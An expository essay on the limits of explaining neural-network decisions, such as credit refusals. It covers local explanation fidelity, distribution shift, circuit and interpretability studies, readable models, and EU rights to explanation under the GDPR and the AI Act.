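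They recommend testing directly whether a feature matters near an applicant, by running the model on many random variations of that feature and checking whether the output changes. Local consistency is useful here if the Lipschitz constant is known, because any large change in the output must then extend over a range of values that random trials are likely to hit. In one of their examples, the model's output changes by at most as much as its inputs, and the test checks whether changing ten features by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. A lender could easily do this for a disputed loan, but would have to repeat the test for every new question and every new applicant.

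## How far explanations hold beyond the inputs tested

An explanation should let people predict a model's decisions about new applicants without running the model on each one. Its *tested range* is the set of inputs on which somebody has compared it with the model. An officer who applies the explanation to an applicant outside that range assumes that the model behaves the same way there, and there is a mathematical justification for that assumption only in some cases.

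### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Suppose a linear explanation starts from the model's score for one applicant and extends it in a straight line, using the gradient at that point. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the gradients at two inputs a distance t apart differ by at most β × t. The explanation's error at a distance s is the total of these differences along the way, which is at most the area of a triangle with base s and height β × s:

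error ≤ (β/2) × s²

With β = 2, the error is at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, but the limit rises to 0.25 at a distance of 0.5 and to 1 at a distance of 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the guarantee excludes almost nothing at a distance of 1. The error stays within a tolerance ε up to a distance of √(2ε/β), which is about 0.22 for a tolerance of 0.05. These distances are only meaningful if all inputs are on a common scale, because income in dollars would otherwise far outweigh years at an address.

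Lenders rarely know β, because it depends on the sharpest bend anywhere in the region. The fastest gradient change an officer finds among a few hundred points is only a lower limit on β, because a sharper bend may lie between those points. The function x + 0.01 sin(10,000x) from the earlier example has a β of one million, so for a tolerance of 0.05, the guarantee covers a change in income of only $63. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on β from the weights of some networks by combining limits for each layer, but the result is usually far too high to be useful because the calculation assumes the worst case in every layer at once.

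A ReLU network like the lender's generally has no β. The neuron discussed earlier computes max(0, 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.30 × years − 1). For the applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 15 and one year at the address, the total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero and its slope with respect to years is also zero. After eight more months at the address, the total reaches zero and the slope jumps to 0.30. The jump happens at a single point, so no fixed rate can bound how fast the slope changes.

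A linear explanation of this neuron is exact for the first eight months and then fails without warning. At three years it still predicts zero, but the neuron outputs 0.4. An engineer with the weights can calculate the distance from an input to the nearest jump, but in a network with 200 such neurons that distance may be very small.

A weaker guarantee holds despite the jumps. If the score is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, the straight line is too, so the two differ by at most 2 × L × s at a distance s. With L = 2, the error at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.4.

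### Fidelity near the applicant and far away

Without a useful guarantee, researchers measure fidelity on a sample, and the result depends on where the sample lies, as Burger (2026) shows in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then chose 50 inputs that the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each input, Burger drew random points from a bell curve, fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on 3,000 points, and tested this surrogate on 4,500 others. The table shows the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities, and how much smaller it was than the error of a constant guess.

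| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared difference | Improvement on a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 26% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 58% |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 79% |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 74% |

The overall error is an average of the errors in the three zones, weighted by their shares of the test points, so it mostly reflects points far from the input that the surrogate is meant to explain. At that input, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average. Burger chose inputs on the border between the two classes, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere, but a lender's borderline applicants are often the ones who most need an explanation.

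When a model has more inputs, even fewer test points fall near the applicant. The same bell curve would put about 0.7 per cent of its points within a distance of 0.3 of the applicant if the model had three inputs, and only about 15 in a million if it had six.

Random variations can also describe people who could not exist. In another experiment, Burger added bell-curve noise to five numerical features in US census records, and 73 per cent of the resulting records broke a physical constraint. Most had negative capital gains or losses, although neither quantity can be below zero. If both are zero for the original person, the noise makes each one negative half the time, so three quarters of the variations contain at least one impossible value. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced no fewer impossible records. The surrogate then has to fit cases that never occur, as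 with NeuroRule's random patients.

LIME's own sampling method, which Burger tested on six features, rarely broke these constraints. But a detector flagged 36 per cent of the variations it generated as unusual, compared with 10 per cent of real records. On real people similar to the one explained, LIME's surrogate had a squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.006 for a surrogate fitted to resampled records. Burger does not attribute the larger error to any single cause, because the two sampling methods differed in several ways.

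Explanations with similar fidelity can also still differ. When Burger shuffled each feature's values among the resampled records, the error on real people barely changed, but the most important feature changed in 20 per cent of the explanations. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8 per cent.

### A certificate for explanations with few features

Researchers can prove something about unchecked inputs if they specify how those inputs arise. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do this for explanations that use a limited number of features. They describe each loan applicant by a list of yes/no statements, such as "income is at least $65,000". An explanation gives weights to at most k of these statements, and the weighted total must equal the model's output for that applicant. In one example, the model gives an applicant an interest rate of 8 per cent, and the explanation is that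 a short credit history adds 11 percentage points and a low debt ratio subtracts 3.

The certificate concerns random variations of the applicant, in which each statement changes independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). A higher σ keeps the variations closer to the applicant. The *fidelity error* measures how far the explanation's total is from the model's output, averaged over all variations. The *relevance error* measures how far the model's output for the applicant differs from its output for variations to which the explanation gives the same total. If the model approves the applicant's loan, a relevance error of 0.02 means that it refuses 2 per cent of those variations.

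Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

When a variation has the same total as the applicant, the explanation gives it the applicant's score, so every relevance error is also a fidelity error. These variations include all those that leave the k chosen statements unchanged, which make up a share (1 + e^−σ)^−k of all variations. Dividing the fidelity error by this share gives the bound on the relevance error. With five features, the bound is 4.8 times the fidelity error for σ = 1, 1.9 times for σ = 2 and 1.3 times for σ = 3.

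This is useful because a lender can estimate the fidelity error by running the model on a sample, whereas minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks in the worst case. But for 100 statements and five features, the theorem requires about 2.9 million runs to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the explanation made no errors in those runs, the certificate for σ = 2 would allow a relevance error of 0.19. Much smaller samples produced good explanations in the experiments, but the theorem does not certify those results.

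The certificate also covers only the artificial variations. Changing each statement independently produces applicants who lose their jobs but keep their incomes, whereas real circumstances often change together. Tightening the bound also narrows its scope. With 100 statements, a variation changes about 27 on average for σ = 1, but only about five for σ = 3.

### When the applicants change

Suppose an explanation matches the lender's network for everyone except people who have moved within the past year, and is always wrong about them. They make up 1 per cent of applicants, so its fidelity is 99 per cent. The lender then opens a branch in a university town, and recent movers rise to 30 per cent of applicants. Neither the network nor the explanation has changed, but the explanation's fidelity falls to 70 per cent.

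Li (2026) proves a general version of this in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. The theorem compares an explanation with the true pattern in the data, but the proof works equally well if the network takes the place of the true pattern. Let A be the region where the explanation does badly, with an average excess error of at least δ. On the original population, the average errors of the explanation and the reference differ by at most ε₀. Now form a new population from the original one, with weight 1 − λ, and cases from A alone, with weight λ. The explanation's excess error on the new population is at least

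λδ − ε₀

For the recent movers, δ is 1, ε₀ is 0.01 and λ is about 0.293, so the theorem guarantees an excess error of at least 28.3 per cent. The actual figure is 30 per cent. The bound is lower because it also covers explanations that did slightly better than the reference on the original population.

This shift replaces 29 per cent of the population, although Li describes the shift needed to expose an explanation's errors as small. A shift can raise an explanation's error rate by at most the share of the population it replaces. If the lender replaced only 5 per cent of its applicants, an explanation that had been wrong for 1 per cent could be wrong for at most 6 per cent. A lender that tracks who applies can therefore calculate the most fidelity an explanation could have lost.

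If the lender has measured fidelity separately for each group, and the explanation's error within each group stays the same, it can calculate the new average from each group's new share of applicants, just as Burger's overall figure follows from the three zones. Choosing the right groups beforehand is difficult. An officer who had divided applicants by income and debt would have seen 99 per cent fidelity and no sign of trouble among recent movers.

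Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that fit about equally well. A combined explanation is still a simplification, so it too will fail when the inputs shift towards the cases it gets wrong. Comparing the separate explanations may be more useful, because the cases on which they disagree are worth checking directly.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

Explanations of a network's internal mechanism describe the computation and not just its results, so they might seem more likely to hold on new kinds of input. Researchers often simplify a network's internal values before interpreting them, for example by plotting them in two dimensions. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested such simplifications in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They put the simplified values back into the network and checked whether it still behaved like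 the original on new kinds of input.

The main task used sequences of nested brackets, such as "[()]{}", with 20 types of bracket. A two-layer transformer had to predict closing brackets whose opening brackets were at least ten positions back. It trained on 200,000 sequences with brackets nested at most ten levels deep. One test set kept the patterns of opening and closing brackets from training but changed the bracket types. A second set had new patterns, and a third had deeper nesting. The original network was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and right about 75 per cent of the time on deeper nesting.

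The network resembled an algorithm that people had already written for this task. Its first layer worked out how deeply each bracket was nested, and its second found the most recent unmatched bracket at the right depth. Friedman and colleagues simplified that second step. An attention head gives each position two lists of numbers, a *query* and a *key*, and attends to the positions whose keys best match the current query. The researchers applied three simplifications:

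- *Dimensionality reduction* kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- *Clustering* replaced each key or query with the average of a group of similar ones.
- *One-hot attention* directed all attention to the single best match instead of spreading it over several positions.

The researchers computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention required no data. With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly all familiar patterns. The two often disagreed on new patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled them. Clustering produced a similar gap between familiar and new patterns.

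One-hot attention erred in the other direction. It closely matched the original network on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting, so someone who took it as a description of the network would have expected too few mistakes.

Judging by the errors, this happened because the simplified keys and queries captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original network needed for unfamiliar sequences. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in the training data can therefore be essential for other inputs. Including unfamiliar sequences when simplifying the network might help, but the researchers warn that important features could still be lost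 if they are too weak.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified networks matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The gaps were largest when the network had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier word. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. The head seemed to copy words from earlier in the text, which requires precise matching.

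### Circuits on new prompts

These networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. A circuit leaves out most of a network at once, so the range of inputs it was tested on may matter even more. Researchers usually report the average faithfulness of a circuit on prompts like those they used to find it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead examined the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. It argues that nobody can claim to understand the model if the circuit behaves differently on some of the inputs, even if its average faithfulness is high.

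Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the prompts more systematically in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. They found a circuit for each version in up to three language models and tested it on other versions of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

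The largest failures occurred in a task where the prompt lists several objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks what is in one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Circuits for positions further apart were less alike. For many other pairs the loss may have been modest, because the researchers counted any drop larger than the expected sampling noise as a failure. All the circuits for continuing a repeated sequence worked in both directions, as did those for three of the five pairs of addition tasks.

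A circuit can have high faithfulness and still contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and found one circuit for both in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. The mixed circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from those two circuits, yet the addition circuit was useless for the box task. A researcher who had mistaken the mixture for one task could not have detected the error from the faithfulness score.

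Two studies of subject–verb agreement, as in "the key to the cabinet is" and "the keys to the cabinet are", suggest different conclusions. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual sentences fell into groups according to the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no connections with those in other groups.

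*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that holds up much better. The researchers reduced one pathway for agreement in Pythia-1B, a 16-layer model, to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons register whether the subject is plural, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons adjust the scores of the possible verbs. The researchers found the circuit using only sentences like the one about the cabinet.

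Two tests of the circuit use pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The *sufficiency* test replaces the circuit's values with those from the other sentence and measures how far the verb scores move towards that sentence's scores. The *necessity* test replaces the circuit's values with averages and measures how much of the preference for the correct verb disappears.

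| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| With a phrase such as "to the cabinet" | 78% | 83% |
| With a clause whose subject is the noun | 86% | 89% |
| With a clause whose object is the noun | 76% | 80% |
| With nothing between noun and verb | 67% | 78% |
| From Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit worked almost as well on the Wikipedia sentences as on the original template, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb. The circuit also covers only one pathway, since a second head carries some of the same information.

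The two studies used different models and also measured different things. Overlap shows whether a search would select the same parts again, whereas Yao and colleagues tested whether the parts they had already selected still influenced the output. A circuit could pass that test on a new template even if a fresh search there would select other components. High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. Finding that two prompts use the same attention heads is therefore weak evidence that they use the same mechanism.

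An explanation may also hold only for the version of the model on which it was tested. Pythia-1B could make verbs agree with their subjects by step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and its accuracy changed little afterwards. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried nearly all the information about the subject. By step 18,000, a head in an earlier layer had become the most important, so an explanation based on the early version would be wrong about which head matters most in the later one.

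### Predictions as a test of the mechanism

A defender of mechanistic explanations can reply that these failures show which explanations were wrong or incomplete. An explanation that identifies the mechanism a model really uses should let us predict what the model will do when the inputs change in a known way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for the science of AI in *Position*. Their example is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar must exist in Madagascar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

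Suppose an engineer claims that the lender's network decides by comparing debt with income. If so, doubling both amounts should leave the decision unchanged, while raising only the debt past the threshold should reverse it. The engineer could write down these predictions before running the network, including some for incomes well outside the original sample. The most useful tests would be cases where a rival explanation, such as a sum of many small adjustments, predicts a different decision. If the engineer also claims that particular neurons make the comparison, disabling them should remove the effect of the debt ratio for the new applicants as well.

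*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found internal values that record whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues changed details that should not affect the comparison. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent, and adding typing errors reduced it to 80 per cent.

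The researchers wanted to predict which of the altered questions the model would get wrong. They copied the internal value for a comparison from the model's run on an altered question into its runs on ordinary questions. If the answers to the ordinary questions changed as the mechanism required, the researchers predicted that the model had answered the altered question correctly. If not, the model had probably failed to make the comparison properly.

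The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the lira sign, their method scored 0.86 and the model's own confidence scored 0.63. When they changed the language of the names in a task that required the model to work out which of two people receives an object, the scores were 0.997 and 0.77. Their method scored highest on eight of ten such changes. Its advantage was smaller on tasks where researchers knew only part of the mechanism, and on one of those tasks the model's confidence scored higher.

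These results are good evidence that some mechanisms remain informative outside the conditions in which researchers found them. However, the method can assess an answer only after running the model on each altered question, so it can warn a user about a doubtful answer but does not predict which kinds of question will produce one.

The method also relies on interventions, which can put a network into states that no real input produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the danger with a tiny network that copies a number. Neurons 1 and 3 hold the number, and neuron 2 always holds zero. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so only neuron 3 affects it on real inputs. Suppose an investigator runs the network on 1 but replaces the sum of neurons 1 and 2 with its value from a run on 5. The usual procedure raises the sum from 1 to 5 by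 adding 2 to each of the two neurons. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which wrongly suggests that the network normally uses neurons 1 and 2 to carry the number to the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the proposed test for illusions would also reject neuron 3, which does carry the number. In their view, such cases are facts about how a network represents information. They also point out that in one of the language-model experiments, the interventions on MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time. The reply weakens the test, but the explanation based on neurons 1 and 2 still fails, because it implies that the network would work without neuron 3, when in fact it would always output zero.

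Researchers can test an explanation without intervening on the model by using it to predict the model's behavior on unseen inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required proper nesting. The training data contained no strings that satisfy only the first rule, such as ")(".

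All the networks classified familiar strings almost perfectly, but their answers on the new ones differed. Most followed one of the two rules. A few classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, although they did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. The shortcut may have been left over from an early stage of training, and the networks' outputs on familiar strings could not have revealed it.

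The researchers then looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings too, so the heads could be used to predict a network's behaviour on strings it had not been tested on. But when the researchers disabled the heads, they found that some types worked against the nesting rule, so heads that predict the rule do not necessarily carry it out. The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on the new ones.

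This last result suggests that even a well-run intervention on part of a circuit may not show what that part does on other inputs. The successful predictions are also limited, because they came from a large population of networks trained on the same simple task, whereas a lender usually has one network and no similar ones on which to check whether a pattern is a reliable sign. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for interpretability.

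## Whether a decision needs a recoverable rule

Researchers can rarely recover a rule from a large network, and the explanations that lenders use instead may fail for unusual applicants. Some engineers and philosophers think this matters less than it seems, because people already accept many decisions that nobody can explain to them. Others conclude that lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid opaque models altogether.

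### Trust in physics and in experts

People who defend accepting unexplained decisions often compare them to findings in physics. Physicists concluded from an enormous quantity of data that a particle called the Higgs boson exists. Hardly anyone outside the field could explain why the data support this, but people accept it because specialists vouch for it and because technology built on physics works. A lender's model might similarly use the transactions of millions of people to set one applicant's credit limit at $14,200. No single fact would determine that amount, and the reasons for it might not fit into a few sentences.

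Other problems may be simple enough for people to understand but too dull to be worth the effort. After months of study, someone could perhaps fully work out how a network prices a new brand of sparkling water, but few people would want to. Critics reply that dull problems often lead to useful generalisations. For example, whatever distinguishes two kinds of blotch on a dental scan might also help dentists catch gum disease early.

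One weakness of the comparison with physics is that nobody has an explanation of how an opaque network reaches its decisions, while a layperson who trusts physicists relies on an explanation that physicists have. Physicists can write down the theory, derive predictions from it and let a rival check each step.

Expert judgement is a closer match to an opaque model. A docter who spots an abnormality on a scan may be unable to state a rule for it, and the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that produced the judgement. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss the objection that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a higher standard than traditional institutions. They also say that engineers usually establish a model's reliability from its record on cases held back from training. If there are enough of these cases and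 future ones resemble them, the record is a good guide, whether or not anyone understands the model.

A model's good record can justify using it for a whole population, but a refused applicant can't learn from it whether their own refusal was a mistake. The same is true of a human expert's record, but an expert can answer questions and consider new facts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. The professor can consider the student's early drafts and handwritten notes, but a network with a fixed list of inputs has no way to receive them.

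Dean Ball's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that people may never be able to explain neural networks perfectly. Ball compares networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order without a designer by keeping whatever works. He draws on Stephen Wolfram's concept of *computational irreducibility*, which applies to a system if nobody can predict what it will do using less computation than the system itself performs. Wolfram thinks machine learning would lose much of its power if developers required the resulting systems to be understandable.

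But irreducibility is a different problem from opacity. Wolfram argues that a person who knows all the rules of an irreducible system may still have no shortcut for predicting it. The lender, by contrast, can run its network in an instant, but nobody knows a rule for its decisions. Ball also doesn't prove that trained networks are irreducible in general, and the network that adds modulo 113 has a one-line formula. In practice, he expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, and he warns that regulations that require perfect explanations are unlikely to hold up over time.

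### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that agreed with a black box in every case could replace it, and one that agrees in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the rest. Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will offend again. A list of three rules, about as accurate as COMPAS, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

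Rudin denied that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or debt. If many models fit the data about equally well, some are likely to be simple. Freiesleben and colleagues also note that interpretability can guide the choice among equally good models. They trained two decision trees on 1,000 German credit records to illustrate explanation methods. The tree with at most three comparisons on each path classified about 73 per cent of the test cases correctly, while the one with up to 16 classified about 68 per cent correctly.

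This is only weak support for Rudin. In those records, 70 per cent of the people were good credit risks, so approving everyone would have been right 70 per cent of the time. On 200 test cases, the short tree classified only six more people correctly than that, and the long tree was a poor model that had overfitted its training data. The medical rules that Kodavanti and colleagues extracted are better evidence, because seven conditions predicted heart disease about as well as a neural network did.

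Readable models can do much worse when people lack the right concepts. In Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub's experiment with polynomials, decision trees were far less accurate than networks until the researchers supplied the number of sign changes. Photographs pose a similar problem, because a single pixel means nothing to a person.

Opponents of Rudin's view add that even a small loss of accuracy can be too much. Suppose two protein clusters, A and B, both indicate cancer in microscope images. A ranks a cancerous cell above a healthy one 99 per cent of the time, and B does so 98.9 per cent of the time. Doctors might prefer a model that relies on B, although it is slightly less accurate, because B looks dangerous to them and A looks harmless. But a model that relies on A is just as easy to explain, since it uses A because A is a sign of cancer, and the doctors simply find that explanation implausible.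 A readable rule can also expose faults that accuracy figures hide, as when the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective.

A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model if it trains a readable and an opaque model and compares them on the same applicants. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument is strong, because a readable model lets applicants see the rule the lender actually uses. That rule may still be unfair. For example, the readable alternative to COMPAS explicitly treats 19-year-old men and women differently.

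### The rule for applying a rule

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that the search for a network's rule is confused. People learn what "cat" means from the way others use the word, and no list of criteria settles every case. A rule for using the word would need an interpretation before anyone could apply it. That interpretation would be another rule needing its own interpretation, and so on, so Demichelis concludes that "there is no rule of the rule".

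In this view, developers turned to neural networks because nobody could write down rules for recognising cats. They trained the networks on examples to find the statistically most efficient way to reach the right label, so they should not be surprised if they can't find a rule afterwards.

The regress also applies to rules that people use without trouble. Someone has to interpret the lender's written policy, for instance to decide what counts as debt, yet a clerk can follow it and an applicant can check the result. A computer doesn't have to interpret a network's weights before multiplying by them. Whether the resulting function has a shorter description depends on that function, so a general argument about language can't show whether one exists.

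One of Demichelis's own examples counts against the stronger conclusion. An image classifier had learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background. "Pictures of snowy landscapes are labelled as wolves" is a useful rule about that classifier, even if it has exceptions. Demichelis uses "explainability" only for accounts with no ambiguity, as in mathematics, but accepts that people can still produce partial interpretations.

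Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know which facts counted against the application and whether the lender had them right. That doesn't require a theory of what "creditworthy" means. Demichelis grants that it would be unacceptable for a liberal society not to attempt an interpretation when systems discriminate against people. But Demichelis doesn't specify in the article how accurate that interpretation has to be, or when it should lead to a different decision.

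### Predicting an algorithm without its rule

People might not need to know a system's rule if they can predict what it will do. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) proposes that people can do this if and only if the algorithm is *available*, *compact* and *aligned*. An algorithm is available if its underlying concept readily comes to mind, compact if its behaviour forms a single concept, and aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. For example, most people could predict whether a large language model will classify a post as political without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

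The researchers tested this on 1,250 people in the United States, using 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. After some practice questions with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

Five of the algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, how factual they seemed or how well written they were, with a language model judging the last two. Participants predicted these algorithms with an average accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the other 20. Accuracy was 79.6 per cent for the least predictable of the five and 61.6 per cent for the most predictable of the others. An algorithm's computational complexity mattered little to how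 predictable it was. For example, people could predict a large language model's ratings of writing quality, but not a ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation.

These results are good evidence that people can predict some opaque models. They are weaker evidence that the three criteria are necessary and sufficient, because alignment nearly guarantees correct predictions by definition. If a person and an algorithm apply the same concept in the same way, the person's predictions will be right. The researchers also created some of the unaligned algorithms by adding random noise, which nobody could have predicted.

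The researchers never told participants the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that knowing it is unimportant either. Anyone who had known about the commas could have counted them. Participants whose description of an algorithm fully matched its design were right 97.5 per cent of the time, but only 133 of the 1,250 gave descriptions that matched completely or strongly.

About 8 per cent of participants scored at least 80 per cent on their predictions even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing in common with it. Many of those who saw the ranking by likes thought it also used replies, retweets or views, which tend to rise with likes. Their predictions would fail for a post with many views and few likes.

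Loan applicants are in a worse position than these participants, because they usually see one decision and get no practice. Even if they could predict the decision perfectly, they wouldn't know from that alone whether it was justified. If a lender refused everyone from one neighbourhood, its decisions would be easy to predict but still open to challenge.

### What European law requires

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on what this means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, states that a company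 making such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how.

According to the Court, handing over the algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

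The ruling includes two of the three demands on a recovered rule: a person must be able to follow the explanation, and it must describe what the company actually did. The Court did not require a rule that matches the model's output for every other customer, so Rao's theorem about explanations with negligible error has little bearing on the ruling. On a strict reading, a readable decision tree fitted to the network's outputs would not satisfy the ruling if the network worked differently.

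The Court's own suggestion is less strict, that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this counterfactual explanation without knowing how its model works, so a local explanation could be part of an adequate answer. But the press release doesn't say that it would always be enough, and a counterfactual alone doesn't describe a procedure or any principles.

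Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a further right when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

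In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the AI Act's timetable. Under the amended *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include Article 86. Taken by itself, the right to an explanation is therefore already in force. However, the law firm Steptoe reports that the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind don't apply until 2 December 2027. The postponed sections include the article that classifies these systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then.

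A lender could meet part of Article 86 without understanding its network, for example by explaining that a score below 0.5 leads to refusal unless an officer intervenes. Explaining the "main elements of the decision" is harder. A local explanation could list the inputs that seem to matter most, but SHAP values can mislead people about what would change a decision. A lender can produce a clear list of factors much more easily than it can establish that the list is right.

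### Evidence for overturning a refusal

The Court also requires that the explanation let the customer challenge the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that local explanations are of limited use for this. They call a decision *epistemically correct* if it follows from applying the lender's chosen threshold to the person's true chance of repayment given the features the lender considers. Any other decision is wrong by the lender's own standards.

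In the German credit data, the long decision tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help. If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

A counterfactual can reveal an error in a model even when the decision it explains is correct. Suppose an applicant's features reduce to one number x between 0 and 1, which is also the true chance of repayment, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. For x below 0.5, the model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x. The lender refuses an applicant at 0.20, where the estimate is 0.40, but would approve the same applicant at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. This counterfactual reveals the model's error at 0.26, although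 the refusal at 0.20 is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and anchors, which can reveal errors near the applicant without showing that this particular decision is wrong.

A counterfactual is much stronger evidence when the complaint is discrimination, a case Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview if only their race had been different, Huang and Grote think that is enough to contest the decision. They also set a lower standard of evidence, under which a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review. By that standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 might be entitled to a review but not yet to the loan.

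Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision, none of which requires a recovered rule. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks that differ only in details such as their random starting weights, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the networks are wrong about this applicant. The lender's training method therefore doesn't settle the case, but this doesn't mean the refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Even if all 100 networks agreed, they could share the same mistake.

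Incorrect data provide a more direct argument. If the lender's records show one year at an address and the applicant can prove it was three, the lender can rerun the network with the correct figure. If the network then approves the loan, the lender has to reverse the refusal or question its own model.

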